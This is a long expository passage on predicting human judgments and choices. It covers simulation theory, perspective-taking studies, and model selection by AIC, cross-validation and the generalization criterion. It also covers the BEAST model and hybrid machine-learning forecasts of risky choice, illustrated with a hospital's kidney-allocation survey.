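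In Saxe's second example, Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often each was responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People claimed credit and blame about equally, but predicted that their spouse would claim more of the good and less of the bad. Short and Riggs point out that the spouses did overstate their part in both kinds of event, because their own actions came to mind more easily than their partner's. They suggest that the predictors failed to simulate this bias because the person they were predicting was feeling stronger emotions.

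An outsider's calmer state doesn't explain the errors of married couples well, because both partners answered the same questions about the same marriage. A wife who simulated her husband would have predicted that he, like her, would overstate his share of both the desirable and the undesirable activities. Kruger and Gilovich also put the question to undergraduates who did not know the couples, and 83% of them explained at least one of the activities by people's wish to look good, a theory that misled them. A nurse could make the same mistake if she assumed that parents would choose Ben out of sympathy for another parent, when they were in fact deciding by years on the waiting list.

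Short and Riggs have a stronger case with the experiment in which people go on believing that they are good at a task after learning that the test was bogus. Lee Ross and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also had people watch the whole session through a one-way mirror. These observers kept believing that the participants who had scored well were good at the task, even after learning that the scores meant nothing. So going through the events in order does make a difference, as Harris had said it would. But the observers showed the bias in their own opinion of the participants, and nobody asked them to forecast what the participants would believe. The result shows that they shared the process, but not that they could use it to predict.

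Nichols and Stich later moved some way towards their opponents. According to Saxe, they noted in a 2003 book that people predict other people's inferences well and their biased decisions badly, and took this as reason to presume that simulation produces the accurate predictions. Heal limits simulation in a similar way, so errors about irrational behavior don't count against her version. Saxe disagreed that accuracy is a sign of simulation, because a rough theory is also right most of the time, which is why people keep it. She proposed a hybrid in which people use their theory of minds to choose the inputs to a simulation and constrain how it runs. This accounts for all the errors, but it gives up the main attraction of simulation, which was that it needed no theory.

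### Imagining compared with asking

Imagining an event can be a worse way to predict how one will feel about it than learning how someone else felt. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2009) compared the two methods in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*. In one experiment, 25 undergraduates predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had information about the person they were going to meet, which let them imagine the date. Others knew only how much another student had enjoyed a date with the same person, and their predictions were closer to how they later felt. The result was the same when 88 undergraduates predicted their reaction to an evaluation by a peer. Both the participants and independent judges had expected information about the event to be the better guide.

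These were predictions of people's own feelings about small events, and the samples were modest. They still bear on the comparison between simulators and outside predictors, because the students who did better were in effect using data from a sample of one. A single stranger's report helped people predict their feelings better than their own simulations did. But this only works if somebody has already been through the event. A respondent who wonders what life is like for Anna would probably learn more from Tim Andrews, who has lived with a pig kidney, than from imagining it, but in the first year of the first such transplant there would have been nobody to ask.

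*Perspective Mistaking* (Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, 2018) is the largest test of whether trying to take another person's perspective makes predictions more accurate. In 25 experiments, some participants were told to do this and others were not. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies, and predicting a spouse's opinions and preferred activities. Most people in a pretest expected the instruction to help. It gave no consistent benefit, and if anything it made predictions slightly less accurate overall, while sometimes making people more confident. Participants given the instruction relied less on their own views, but what they replaced them with was no more accurate.

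This last finding complicates the idea that simulators fail mainly because they project their own views onto others. Setting those views aside does not supply the missing information about the other person. However, several of the tasks, such as spotting a fake smile, involve no reasoning that an observer could rehearse, so they reveal little about simulation in Heal's sense. The comparison group may also have been simulating without being told to, in which case the experiments measured the effect of trying harder. Perspective taking also did not help in the predictions about spouses, which come closest to the hospital's problem.

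In a final experiment, Eyal and colleagues let some participants get the other person's perspective by talking with them, which improved accuracy. It is unsurprising that people can report opinions better after hearing them, but the other participants were imagining the mind of someone they already knew well, as relatives must when a patient can no longer speak. The nurse who wants to predict the public's verdict on Anna would do better to spend an hour talking to a few members of the public about pig kidneys than imagining what they think.

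## How can a test tell whether a model extrapolates?

Before the hospital uses its points equation on Anna, it needs evidence that the equation works for patients unlike those in its surveys. Most standard ways of comparing models don't provide this evidence, because they measure how well a model describes the kind of data its builders already have.

A close fit to existing data is the weakest evidence that a model extrapolates. *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2000) illustrates this with models of how memory fades over time. A straight line contradicts what researchers know about forgetting, but it may fit a small, noisy data set about as well as any other model. A polynomial with many terms, such as $a + bx + cx^2 + dx^3 + \dots$, also contradicts what they know, but it can closely fit almost any large data set.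 Scientists want a model built on sound principles, even if some of its details are wrong, but that model may be rejected in favor of the line when data are scarce and the polynomial when they are plentiful.

### What AIC and cross-validation estimate

Researchers have ways of correcting for a flexible model's advantage. One is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which adds a penalty for each parameter:

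$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here *k* is the number of parameters, and *L*, the likelihood, is the probability that the fitted model gives to the answers people actually gave. Researchers pick the model with the lowest AIC. Suppose the hospital compares its points equation with a flexible model that has 50 more parameters and whose log-likelihood is higher by 0.01 per answer. With *N* answers, the flexible model's AIC minus that of the points equation is

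$$2 \times 50 - 2 \times 0.01 \times N = 100 - 0.02N$$

The difference is +80 with 1,000 answers, so the hospital would keep the points equation, but it is −100 with 10,000 answers, so the hospital would switch. The penalty stays at 100 while the advantage in fit grows with the number of answers, so in a large enough survey even a tiny advantage per answer outweighs the penalty.

Cross-validation is a held-out test, usually repeated with different random splits of the data. In large samples, it adds almost no information beyond the original fit. If 70% of the public would choose a certain patient, two halves of 50 answers each might easily show 64% and 76%, and a model that had fitted the noise in one half would do badly on the other. Two halves of 50,000 answers each will almost always agree to within a point, so a model that fits the first half closely will fit the second closely too.

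Neither method is faulty. Myrvold and Harper (2002) explain in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference* that AIC estimates how well a model would fit a repetition of the same experiment. Cross-validation estimates much the same thing. If the hospital planned to run its old survey again, the flexible model would be the better choice.

Myrvold and Harper show that a model can fit data well in one range and fail outside it. They drew 100 noisy points from a bell-shaped curve, with *x* between −1 and 1, and found that a sum of waves with five terms fitted them well. But all the waves repeat every two units, so at *x* = 2 the fitted curve is back near its peak while the true curve has fallen close to zero.

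A model can also fail between old observations. Kepler's law relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit. Myrvold and Harper compare it with a curve that has five adjustable numbers and passes very close to the values for the six planets known in Kepler's time. The curve will predict new measurements of those six planets better than the law does, but the law is more reliable for a planet at any other distance, including one between two of the six.

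Plonsky and colleagues tested the models entered in their competition on whole choice problems held out of the training data, which is a harder test than a random split of answers. But those problems came from the same space as the training problems, so the results don't show how well the models would do outside it.

### The generalization criterion

Busemeyer and Wang's alternative is the generalization criterion, the test on a second design with the parameters unchanged, which develops a suggestion that Charles Mosier made in 1951. They call the first design the calibration design, $X_1$, and the second the generalization design, $X_2$. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the results people produce in the two designs, $\theta_a(S_1)$ the parameters of model *a* estimated from the first set of results, and $Q_a$ the forecasts that model *a* makes with them. *D* is any measure of the gap between forecasts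 and results, such as the sum of squared errors. To compare models *a* and *b*, researchers calculate

$$g = D[Q_a(X_2, \theta_a(S_1)),\, S_2] - D[Q_b(X_2, \theta_b(S_1)),\, S_2]$$

Let *g* be model *a*'s squared error minus model *b*'s, so a positive *g* favors model *b*. Suppose a hospital fits both models to a survey about patients who have waited up to five years, then asks about a pair in which one patient has waited nine years. Model *a* predicts that 70% of respondents will choose the longer-waiting patient, model *b* predicts 85%, and 80% do. The squared errors are 100 and 25, so *g* is 75 and the hospital chooses model *b*.

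The full procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the conditions into a calibration design that can pin down the parameters and a generalization design on which the models are likely to disagree.
2. Find the parameters that bring each model closest to the calibration results.
3. Check that these estimates are precise, and choose the designs again if they are not.
4. Use the same parameters to forecast the generalization results, and check that the models' forecasts differ enough to tell them apart. If they don't, return to step 1.
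5. Measure how far each model's forecasts are from what people did in the generalization design.
6. Select the model with the smallest error.

Extra parameters give a model no automatic advantage in step 5, because the researchers fixed their values before looking at the new results. Large samples also make the test more informative. Busemeyer and Wang still see a use for cross-validation when data are scarce, and suggest it could help researchers choose which models to enter in the harder test.

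### A polynomial that turns the wrong way

Busemeyer and Wang's first example is an invented market, so they know the true answer. Consumers decide whether to buy products whose utility, or value to the buyer, runs from 0.01 to 5.00 in steps of 0.01. The true share of buyers follows an S-shaped curve from almost 0% to almost 100%. Busemeyer and Wang fitted three models to the 350 levels up to 3.50 and tested them on the 150 levels above that. They used the true percentages, as if they had surveyed infinitely many consumers.

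One model is a straight line. Another is a polynomial with four parameters, $a + bx + cx^2 + dx^3$. The third, which they call principled, is the logistic curve, the formula that turned the gap between Anna's score and Ben's into a probability. It isn't the true curve, but like the true curve it always rises and never leaves the range from 0% to 100%. The published parameters, with utility measured from the middle of the fitted range, give these forecasts:

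| Utility | True share of buyers | Logistic curve | Polynomial | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 73% | 72% | 62% |
| 3.50 | 96% | 97% | 94% | 104% |
| 4.00 | 98% | 99% | 86% | 118% |
| 5.00 | 100% | 100% | 39% | 145% |

Busemeyer and Wang scored each model by how far its log-likelihood fell below the true curve's, so a perfect score is 0. On the calibration levels, the polynomial scored 0.21, the logistic curve 1.61 and the line 15.85. The logistic curve did worse than the polynomial largely because it predicts that 8% of people will buy the cheapest products, when almost nobody does.

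On the generalization levels the order reversed: the logistic curve scored 3.64 and the polynomial 9.56. The line has no score because all its forecasts were above 100%. The paper reports the same two scores for a second test with other ranges. They probably belong to that test, because the forecasts in the table imply an even wider gap for the first.

The polynomial fails because its formula doesn't require the curve to keep rising. The best fit to the first 350 levels peaks at a utility of about 3.3 and then turns down. Inside the fitted range the downturn is too slight to hurt accuracy, so a held-out test on levels up to 3.50 would have favored the polynomial. By 5.00 it predicts that fewer than half of consumers will buy a product that nearly everyone wants.

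In the second test, Busemeyer and Wang used a polynomial of higher degree, fitted the models only to the 100 levels from 1.51 to 2.50, and tested them on the other 400. The polynomial again fitted better and extrapolated worse. But when they fitted the models to all 500 levels, the polynomial did better, scoring 0.006 against the logistic curve's 1.75. So a flexible model predicts better when the data cover every condition that matters, and the hospital would have little need for principles if it could survey people about pig kidneys in every combination with age, dependents and waiting time.

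### Raising the stakes

Their other example comes from an experiment in which college students chose between two risky actions, each of which could win or lose money depending on which of two events happened. Busemeyer and Wang used 17 conditions with small to medium payoffs for calibration and 12 with large payoffs for generalization. So that they would again know which model produced the data, they fitted a model to the students' choices and used it to generate 2,000 artificial choices in each condition, repeating this 55 times.

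In that model, people choose less consistently when the difference in value between the two actions varies a lot from one outcome to the other. The chance of choosing the better action depends on *d*/*v*, where *d* is the average difference in value and *v* is the variance of that difference. If all the payoffs double, *d* doubles and *v* quadruples, so the ratio halves (treating value as proportional to money). If *d* and *v* are both 1 before the doubling, a model that uses the ratio and one that uses *d* alone both forecast that 73% of people will choose the better action. After the doubling, the first forecasts 62% and the second 88%. Testing only on the original payoffs could not have distinguished the two models.

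Busemeyer and Wang compared three models. One had six parameters but left out the variance. Another included the variance but had only two parameters and wrongly treated value as proportional to money. The six-parameter model did better in calibration, with an AIC of 45 against 177. But on the large payoffs, its error relative to the true model was 74,216, while the two-parameter model's was 272. The third model, a crude one with one parameter and no variance, also did better than the six-parameter model, with an error of 6,420.

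The comparison somewhat favored the winning model, because the artificial choices came from decision field theory, which Busemeyer had helped to develop, and the winning model shared that theory's central idea. The example shows that the test can identify a model with the right principle when one is among the candidates. It is much weaker evidence that human choices follow that principle.

### Eight models and two card games

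*Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2008) used the criterion to compare eight models of how people learn from wins and losses. Participants played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks and learn by experience which ones pay, and a related game called the Soochow Gambling Task. The researchers estimated each model's parameters for each person from one game and used them unchanged to predict that person's choices in the other.

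The models were evaluated on their fit after the fact and on their short-term and long-term forecasts for the new game. Models that used prospect theory's value curve could make predictions that generalized. But the best learning rule for short-term forecasts was different from the best one for long-term forecasts.

A short-term forecast usually predicts a player's next choice from everything she has done so far. If she has taken ten cards in a row from the same deck, a rule that expects people to repeat themselves will do well, even if it doesn't explain why she likes that deck. A long-term forecast has to predict a whole series of choices from the parameters alone, so errors build up and knowing her habits doesn't help. The hospital's problem is closer to long-term forecasting, because the hospital has no earlier answers about pig kidneys to use.

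Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008), in *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, found that the decay-reinforcement rule fitted the data better than its rival but generalized poorly. Under this rule, the attraction of every option fades with time, and each payoff adds to the attraction of the option just chosen. The parameters estimated for an individual were also inconsistent from one task to another.

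### How far one success reaches

A model that passes one generalization test may fail another. The philosopher Malcolm Forster made this point in 2000 with another S-shaped curve, which climbs from near 0 to near 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 5. The task is to predict the curve between 3.5 and 5 from its values up to 3.5. The forecaster can't see the later values, so has to choose a model by a nearer test, fitting each candidate up to 2.5 and checking its predictions from 2.5 to 3.5. *Forster (2000) replication*, a notebook by Tim Huegerich, re-creates the exercise without noise. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) as a percentage of the curve's full height.

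| Model | Error in the nearer test (2.5 to 3.5) | Error in the real task (3.5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through zero | 17% | 19% |
| Straight line | 9% | 29% |
| Parabola | 29% | 50% |
| Cubic polynomial | 23% | 35% |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 12% | 92% |

The ordinary straight line does best in the nearer test, and the fourth-degree polynomial comes second. In the real task, the polynomial does by far the worst, and the straight line does worse than a line forced through zero, which came third in the nearer test. The line through zero does well mostly by luck. The true curve levels off at the top, and the nearer test barely reaches that part.

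Huegerich (2025), in *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, still defends choosing by the nearer test. He argues that if any reliable way of predicting exists, it must already have succeeded at similar predictions, so the method with the best record on those is the sensible choice. His advice holds up fairly well here, since the straight line remains better than all three curved models in the real task. He also notes that an S-shaped formula would have beaten every candidate. No one included one, and a generalization test can only rank the models that researchers enter.

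Huegerich's rule depends on which past predictions count as similar, and he accepts that people may disagree about this. Suppose the hospital finds that its equation, fitted to patients under 75, also predicts verdicts on patients of 85. The equation has then extrapolated successfully, but whether that is evidence about Anna's case depends on whether having a working pig kidney is similar to being ten years older, which the survey can't settle.

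Busemeyer and Wang think that a skilled researcher's division of the conditions into fitting and test sets will usually be more revealing than a random one. That is probably true, because a random division mostly leaves the test conditions surrounded by ones the model was fitted to. But a researcher who knows where a rival model goes wrong can choose those conditions for the test. Drawing many random divisions prevents this but makes the test easier. Economists have since proposed a measure called transfer error, which averages over many pairs of data sets.

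### What a failure means

When a model fails, the cause may lie outside the theory behind it. Researchers cannot test a theory without adding assumptions about matters it leaves open, and *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2024) shows that these assumptions are hard to keep track of. The Psychonomic Society's summary for general readers, *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, gives the example of a study whose measure of alertness may be a poor one, so that a disappointing result does not refute the theory. The hospital's equation makes an assumption of this kind by giving every year of waiting the same 0.3 points. If respondents give no weight to years beyond the tenth, the equation will fail for a patient who has waited fifteen, but the idea that people add up considerations may still be sound.

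This lets a theory's defenders easily explain away any failure, much as simulation theorists did by appealing to wrong inputs. Researchers can partly address this by stating before the test which assumptions they are willing to give up.

A generalization test also relies on parameter invariance, the assumption that a model's parameters have the same values in both designs. Researchers often check this by joint fitting. They fit one set of parameters to all the conditions together, then fit a version with separate parameters for each condition. If the second version fits hardly any better, they conclude that the parameters are invariant.

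Robinson, Adelman and Yu (2026), in *Flexibility and misspecification in invariance testing*, argue that a generalization test can be stronger than joint fitting because it also responds to misspecification, meaning that the model has the wrong form. For example, Busemeyer and Wang's polynomial fitted all 500 levels of utility almost perfectly with one set of parameters. Separate sets could hardly have done better, so joint fitting would not have revealed that the polynomial had the wrong form. The generalization test did reveal it, because the parameters had to come from the old levels alone.

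However, this sensitivity makes a failure harder to interpret, since the model may have the wrong form or people may behave differently in the new conditions. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* ran into this difficulty when it compared parameters estimated from the same people in different learning tasks. Some parameters carried over moderately, but learning rates, which describe how strongly a person responds to each new outcome, did not. Some even changed with age in opposite directions in different tasks.

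People may learn differently in different tasks, but the same researchers point out another possible explanation. People's earlier choices tend to influence their later ones, whatever the outcome was. Two of the three models left this influence out, and the third included only the most recent choice. This could have biased the learning rates by a different amount in each task. The researchers saw no practical way to rule that out, because nobody can include every possible parameter.

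It helps if a parameter measures something real that can be estimated from several kinds of evidence. In Myrvold and Harper's example, astronomers use Newton's law to estimate from each planet's orbit how strongly the sun would pull on a body at some other distance. For a distance seven times the Earth's, the estimates from the six planets agree to within 1%. That agreement is a reason to trust the law where there are no planets, whereas the coefficients of a polynomial fitted to the same orbits don't measure anything in particular. If the weight for a year of waiting were 0.3 for each of kidneys, livers and hearts, the hospital would have some evidence of this sort. It would be weaker, because people's different reasons for counting years could all produce the same weight.

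Anna's case raises another difficulty. Busemeyer and Wang note that their method works for models that connect a measured quantity, such as utility, to behavior by a continuous rule, but not for models that need a new parameter for each new condition. The points equation can extend its rule from five years of waiting to nine, but it has no rule that leads from dialysis to a pig kidney. If the hospital adds a term for pig kidneys, it has to estimate the weight from answers about pig kidneys, which are the answers it was trying to forecast.

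They allow a weaker version of the test for such cases, in which researchers estimate the same number of extra parameters for each model in the new design. The hospital could ask the public about a few patients with pig kidneys, use the answers to set one new weight in each of two competing models, and compare the models' forecasts for other patients with pig kidneys. This comparison would be fair, but it would test only how each model combines the new feature with the old ones. It would also need real answers in step 5, and nobody can collect those about a world where pig kidneys have lasted fifteen years.

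## Do machine-learned models beat behavioral theories on new gambles?

Researchers have collected more data for testing predictions about gambles than about most other human choices. An experimenter can describe a gamble in a few numbers, change one of them to make a new problem, and pay people according to the outcome. The main tests used held-out gambles, the easiest kind of new case. Models that learned from data alone lost to the best behavioral theory when trained on a few hundred gambles, but beat the older theories when trained on thousands. Hybrid models did best at both sizes, though their lead was tiny with a few hundred gambles.

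### Three forecasts for one gamble

Suppose an experimenter offers people a choice between $0 for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $80. The gamble's expected value, its average payoff over many plays, is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = $1. Anyone who maximizes expected value will take it.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces the dollars and the probabilities with subjective versions of both:

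$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\, v(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a possible payoff and $p_i$ its probability. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016), in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, used these common formulas for the two functions:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.77} & \text{for gains} \\ -1.0023\,|x|^{0.9} & \text{for losses} \end{cases} \qquad \pi(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

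with γ = 0.79 for gains and 0.87 for losses. The exponents below 1 in *v* mean that each extra dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The function π gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

In the example, winning $10 has a subjective value of 5.89 and its 90% chance has a weight of 0.832, which multiply to 4.90. Losing $80 has a value of −51.7 and its 10% chance has a weight of 0.128, which multiply to −6.62. The total is −1.72, less than the value of $0, so prospect theory forecasts that people will refuse the gamble. To forecast what share of people will refuse, modelers use a stochastic version, which turns the difference in value between accepting and refusing into a probability, much as the hospital's equation does with the difference between two patients' scores.

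BEAST, short for best estimate and sampling tools, comes from Erev, Ert and colleagues, in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017). It has no weighting function. The version that *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes works as follows:

1. The program creates 4,000 simulated people. Each has six properties with randomly chosen values, such as how many outcomes she imagines and how erratic she is. BEAST's builders set the ranges by fitting them to past choices.
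2. Each simulated person estimates the expected value of both options and takes the difference.
3. She imagines one or more outcomes of each option and takes the difference between the averages. To imagine an outcome she uses one of four tools. The unbiased tool draws outcomes with their real probabilities. The others treat all outcomes as equally likely, assume the worst outcome, or register only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss.
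4. She adds the two differences and a random error, and takes the gamble if the total favors it. The error is smaller when one option is plainly better than the other.
5. The share of simulated people who take the gamble is the forecast.

If a simulated person imagines a single outcome and makes no random error, with the unbiased tool she imagines winning $10, and so takes the gamble, 90% of the time. The gain-or-loss tool also leads her to take it 90% of the time, the equal-chances tool 50%, and the worst-outcome tool never. If she uses the four tools equally often, her chance of taking the gamble is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 57.5%.

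BEAST also assumes that people rely more on the unbiased tool once they have seen some results. If this person comes to use it 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, her chance of taking the gamble rises to 77%. (Both mixtures are invented.) The unbiased tool favors whichever option turns out better most often, which is what avoiding regret means in BEAST. Prospect theory has no term for experience, so its forecast stays the same however many times people play. BEAST can produce both patterns that Noti and colleagues describe, in which people tend to overweight rare events when they decide from a description and underweight them when they decide from experience.

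It is safer to treat BEAST as a behavioral theory written as a procedure than as a simulator. It runs a hypothesized thought process in thousands of simulated people, but it would simulate human decision-making only if people really decide this way, and accurate forecasts cannot establish that.

### The contests of 2015 and 2018

BEAST's builders organized a public contest in 2015. They released 90 problems with people's choices: 30 that reproduced 14 known anomalies, including those that had inspired prospect theory, and 60 generated at random by computer. Participants made 25 choices in each problem and saw no outcomes until after the sixth. For 60 new random problems, entrants had to predict how often people would choose one of the options in each block of five choices.

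The organizers scored entries by their average squared error, multiplied by 100. BEAST, which they had published as a baseline, scored 0.98, equivalent to an error of about 10 percentage points. Of the 25 entries, 14 were variants of BEAST. One of them, which Cohen and Cohen describe in *DC44*, scored 0.88. Noti and colleagues entered a machine-learning method that used features drawn from BEAST and prospect theory. It scored 1.24 and came 14th, behind 13 variants of BEAST. The average entry scored 1.47.

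No model based on prospect theory reached the top ten. But the organizers had designed both the problems and the baseline, and anyone who started from the published BEAST program had a strong entry before making any changes, which partly explains why so many BEAST variants were at the top. Prospect theory had also done better in an earlier contest. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) reports that a stochastic variant of it gave the best predictions for gambles that people chose from descriptions alone.

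Plonsky and colleagues ran the 2018 contest, which provided 210 problems for fitting, including the 150 from 2015, and again used 60 new ones for the test. The organizers also converted the squared errors into a more intuitive score, the equivalent number of observations (ENO), which is the number of people a forecaster would have to observe before their average predicted the next person better than the model does.

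The reasoning behind it is simple. People differ, so even the true average of the whole population predicts an individual imperfectly. Let $s^2$ be the variance of individuals' choice rates around that average. If a forecaster uses the average of *n* people, sampling error adds $s^2/n$ to her expected squared error. If she uses a model that misses the true average by *d*, the model adds $d^2$. The two methods are equally good when

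$$\frac{s^2}{n} = d^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

This *n* is the ENO. For example, if the variance is 0.12, a model that misses by 10 percentage points has an ENO of 0.12 / 0.01 = 12, and a model that misses by 5 points has an ENO of 48.

The winning entry, a hybrid by Bourgin, Peterson and three colleagues, had an ENO of 23.7. It took the same inputs as the hybrid that Plonsky and colleagues had built from BEAST, but used a more powerful learning method. The best entry without machine learning, also largely based on BEAST, came second with 22.7. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioral theory came 16th with 15.2, significantly worse than the winner.

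By the formula above, the theory-free entry's error was about 25% larger than the winner's, while the second-placed entry's was only 2% larger. The 2% gap could easily be chance, since the organizers could not statistically separate the winner from 14 other entries. The 25% gap is better established as a difference between those two models, but a single entry is a small sample of what theory-free methods can do. The organizers had also looked for a good baseline that did not use a theory's forecasts and failed to find one.

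Plonsky and colleagues then compared BEAST with better-known theories on the 48 test problems that stated every probability, using only the choices people made before seeing any results. The older theories were designed for these conditions. They included prospect theory; decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by comparing it with others that come to mind; and the priority heuristic, in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. The researchers also gave each theory's forecast to a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows the ENO in each case.

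| Theory | Theory alone | Theory plus random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory, stochastic | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Prospect theory, all-or-nothing | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

The all-or-nothing version of prospect theory predicts that everyone will make the same choice, so its forecasts are no better than those based on watching one person choose. Converting the differences in value between options into choice probabilities helps more than adding machine learning does. BEAST had some advantage because the organizers fitted it to all the training problems, but fitted the competing models only to problems of the kind being tested. This advantage is unlikely to explain why BEAST scored twice as high as prospect theory.

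Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) argue in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* that BEAST succeeds because it assumes people doubt the probabilities they read, use the description to recall similar situations, and choose what worked best in them. Prospect theory assumes that people understand and believe those probabilities. The explanation comes from one of BEAST's inventors, and the scores alone cannot confirm it, because BEAST differs from prospect theory in several ways.

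He, Analytis and Bhatia, however, compared 58 published models on a large set of gambles and found that a variant of prospect theory was the most accurate (discussed in Agassi and Plonsky, 2024, *Beyond analytic bounds*). They tested predictions of individuals' choices, whereas the main contests tested predictions of group averages, and the gambles differed too. BEAST's lead on the contests' problems may therefore not extend to gambles in general.

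### What more data changed

The theory-free entry in 2018 learned from 210 problems, each described by a dozen numbers, so most new gambles are unlike any it has seen. Bourgin and colleagues used artificial choices generated by BEAST to fill these gaps without running thousands of experiments.

The researchers generated about 100,000 gambles of the 2015 kind and 85,000 of the 2018 kind, and recorded BEAST's forecast for each. They excluded every contest problem from these artificial gambles, so the networks could not have trained on a test problem in advance. After training the networks on the forecasts, they trained them on real choices in very small steps so that the networks would keep most of what they had learned.

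The resulting networks were more accurate than any earlier model on both contests' data, using only the numbers that participants had seen and no features based on psychology. However, the test was not blind like the contest itself, because the answers were already public and Bourgin and colleagues had compared about 20,000 settings of the networks. The networks also depended on theory, since nearly all the information they started with came from BEAST.

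The same paper introduced choices13k, a data set with more than 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 gambles. It has about 18 judgments per gamble, whereas about a hundred people made 25 choices each in every problem of the 2018 contest. The contest data are better for estimating the exact share of people who accept one gamble, but choices13k is much better for learning how that share changes from one gamble to the next, because most new gambles will be similar to some in it. Training the networks on BEAST first still reduced their errors on choices13k and the amount of data they needed to reach a given accuracy.

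Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used data of this kind to find out which assumptions make theories inaccurate. They built neural networks that had to obey a theory but could otherwise take any form. In prospect theory, for example, the value of a gamble must be a sum of weighted values, but *v* need not be a power of the payoff and π need not follow the formula above. A network can learn the shapes of both curves from people's choices, so a poor choice of formula does not count against the theory.

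These networks can be arranged so that each contains the one before it as a special case. Expected value uses payoffs and probabilities as stated. Expected utility theory allows any curve for payoffs, prospect theory adds a curve for probabilities, and a looser model can assign each gamble any value that doesn't depend on the other gambles on offer. An unconstrained network drops this last condition. If the error falls a lot at one step, the assumption removed at that step was making predictions much worse.

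The assumption that people value each option in isolation turned out to be the one that hurt predictions. Prospect theory values the gamble in the example at −1.72 whether the alternative is $0 for sure or a certain loss of $5. *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021), a commentary on the study, identifies this assumption as the key problem with popular theories and links it to their poor results in the contests. BEAST avoids part of the problem because its gain-or-loss tool depends on the range of payoffs across both options.

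Peterson and colleagues also found a theory that predicted choices as well as the unconstrained network. It was a version of prospect theory in which loss aversion and the weighting of probabilities depend on the context, according to Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (2024). In the summary in *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, people use a mixture of earlier theories, and the mixture depends on features of the gamble such as its largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs vary.

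With enough data, machine learning beat the existing theories, but a new theory then matched its accuracy. The network's advantage had come from a pattern that researchers could describe once they found it. The new theory can also reach the same accuracy from less data because it already has the right structure. Finding such a theory will not always be possible. Reichman and colleagues point to problems in which a computer can quickly find an accurate predictor, but would probably need an impractical amount of time to find an equally accurate one of a simple, prescribed form.

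### BEAST-GB

The 2018 winner is now called BEAST-GB. GB stands for gradient boosting, a method that builds small decision trees in sequence, training each new tree on the errors left by the earlier ones. The model uses inputs taken from BEAST and the numbers that describe each problem.

In the contest, its forecasts correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, so the trees mostly made small corrections. This makes the model easier to interpret than other machine-learned models, since BEAST's mechanisms account for most of each forecast. The small corrections also explain why machine learning added so little with 210 problems.

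*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) extends the comparison to two large data sets. BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioral models. It also predicted well in experimental settings it was not trained on. The hybrid was still more accurate where BEAST alone did poorly, which suggests that a theory can be a useful input even when its own forecasts are wrong. Decision trees can correct a theory's forecasts as long as those forecasts separate the gambles people like from the ones they don't. For example, if a theory always forecast that 30% of people would choose a gamble when 60% did, and 40% when 80% did, the trees could learn the correction.

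Another way to combine machine learning with behavioral theory is to train the theory itself on data. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky's *BEAST-Net* rewrites BEAST as a function that can be trained like a neural network, so its parameters come from data while its basic logic stays in place.

BEAST still misses some of what people do. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) measured how well a few simple rules, such as taking the option whose most likely payoff is higher, could account for each person's choices. For 53% of the 686 people in data from the 2018 contest, the real choices followed a few rules more closely than choices generated by BEAST did. The figure for prospect theory was 62%, but it fell to 23% when Seror also allowed for chance in which problems people faced, and BEAST's figure would probably fall too. The average departure was also small. Still, BEAST's high scores in the main contests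 are for predicting group averages, which a model can do accurately while being wrong about how individuals decide.

The hospital could use the same approach by giving a learning method its survey answers and the forecasts of its points equation. The 2018 comparison suggests that the gain would depend heavily on the equation. A random forest given BEAST's forecasts had an ENO of 16.8, while one given the priority heuristic's forecasts had an ENO of 3.7, although both learned from the same choices. Researchers had decades of experiments on gambles from which to build a theory as good as BEAST, but the hospital has nothing comparable for kidneys.

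## Do models of risky choice transfer to new data sets and experiments?

In both choice prediction contests, the test gambles came from the same space of problems as the training gambles, and the organizers recruited participants from the same two Israeli universities. Most forecasters have neither advantage. Two kinds of change can make fitted models less accurate on other data sets. When the new data contain different gambles, behavioral theories tend to do better than theory-free predictors. Theory helps little, however, when the new participants respond differently to the same sort of gamble.

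### Forty-four groups of people

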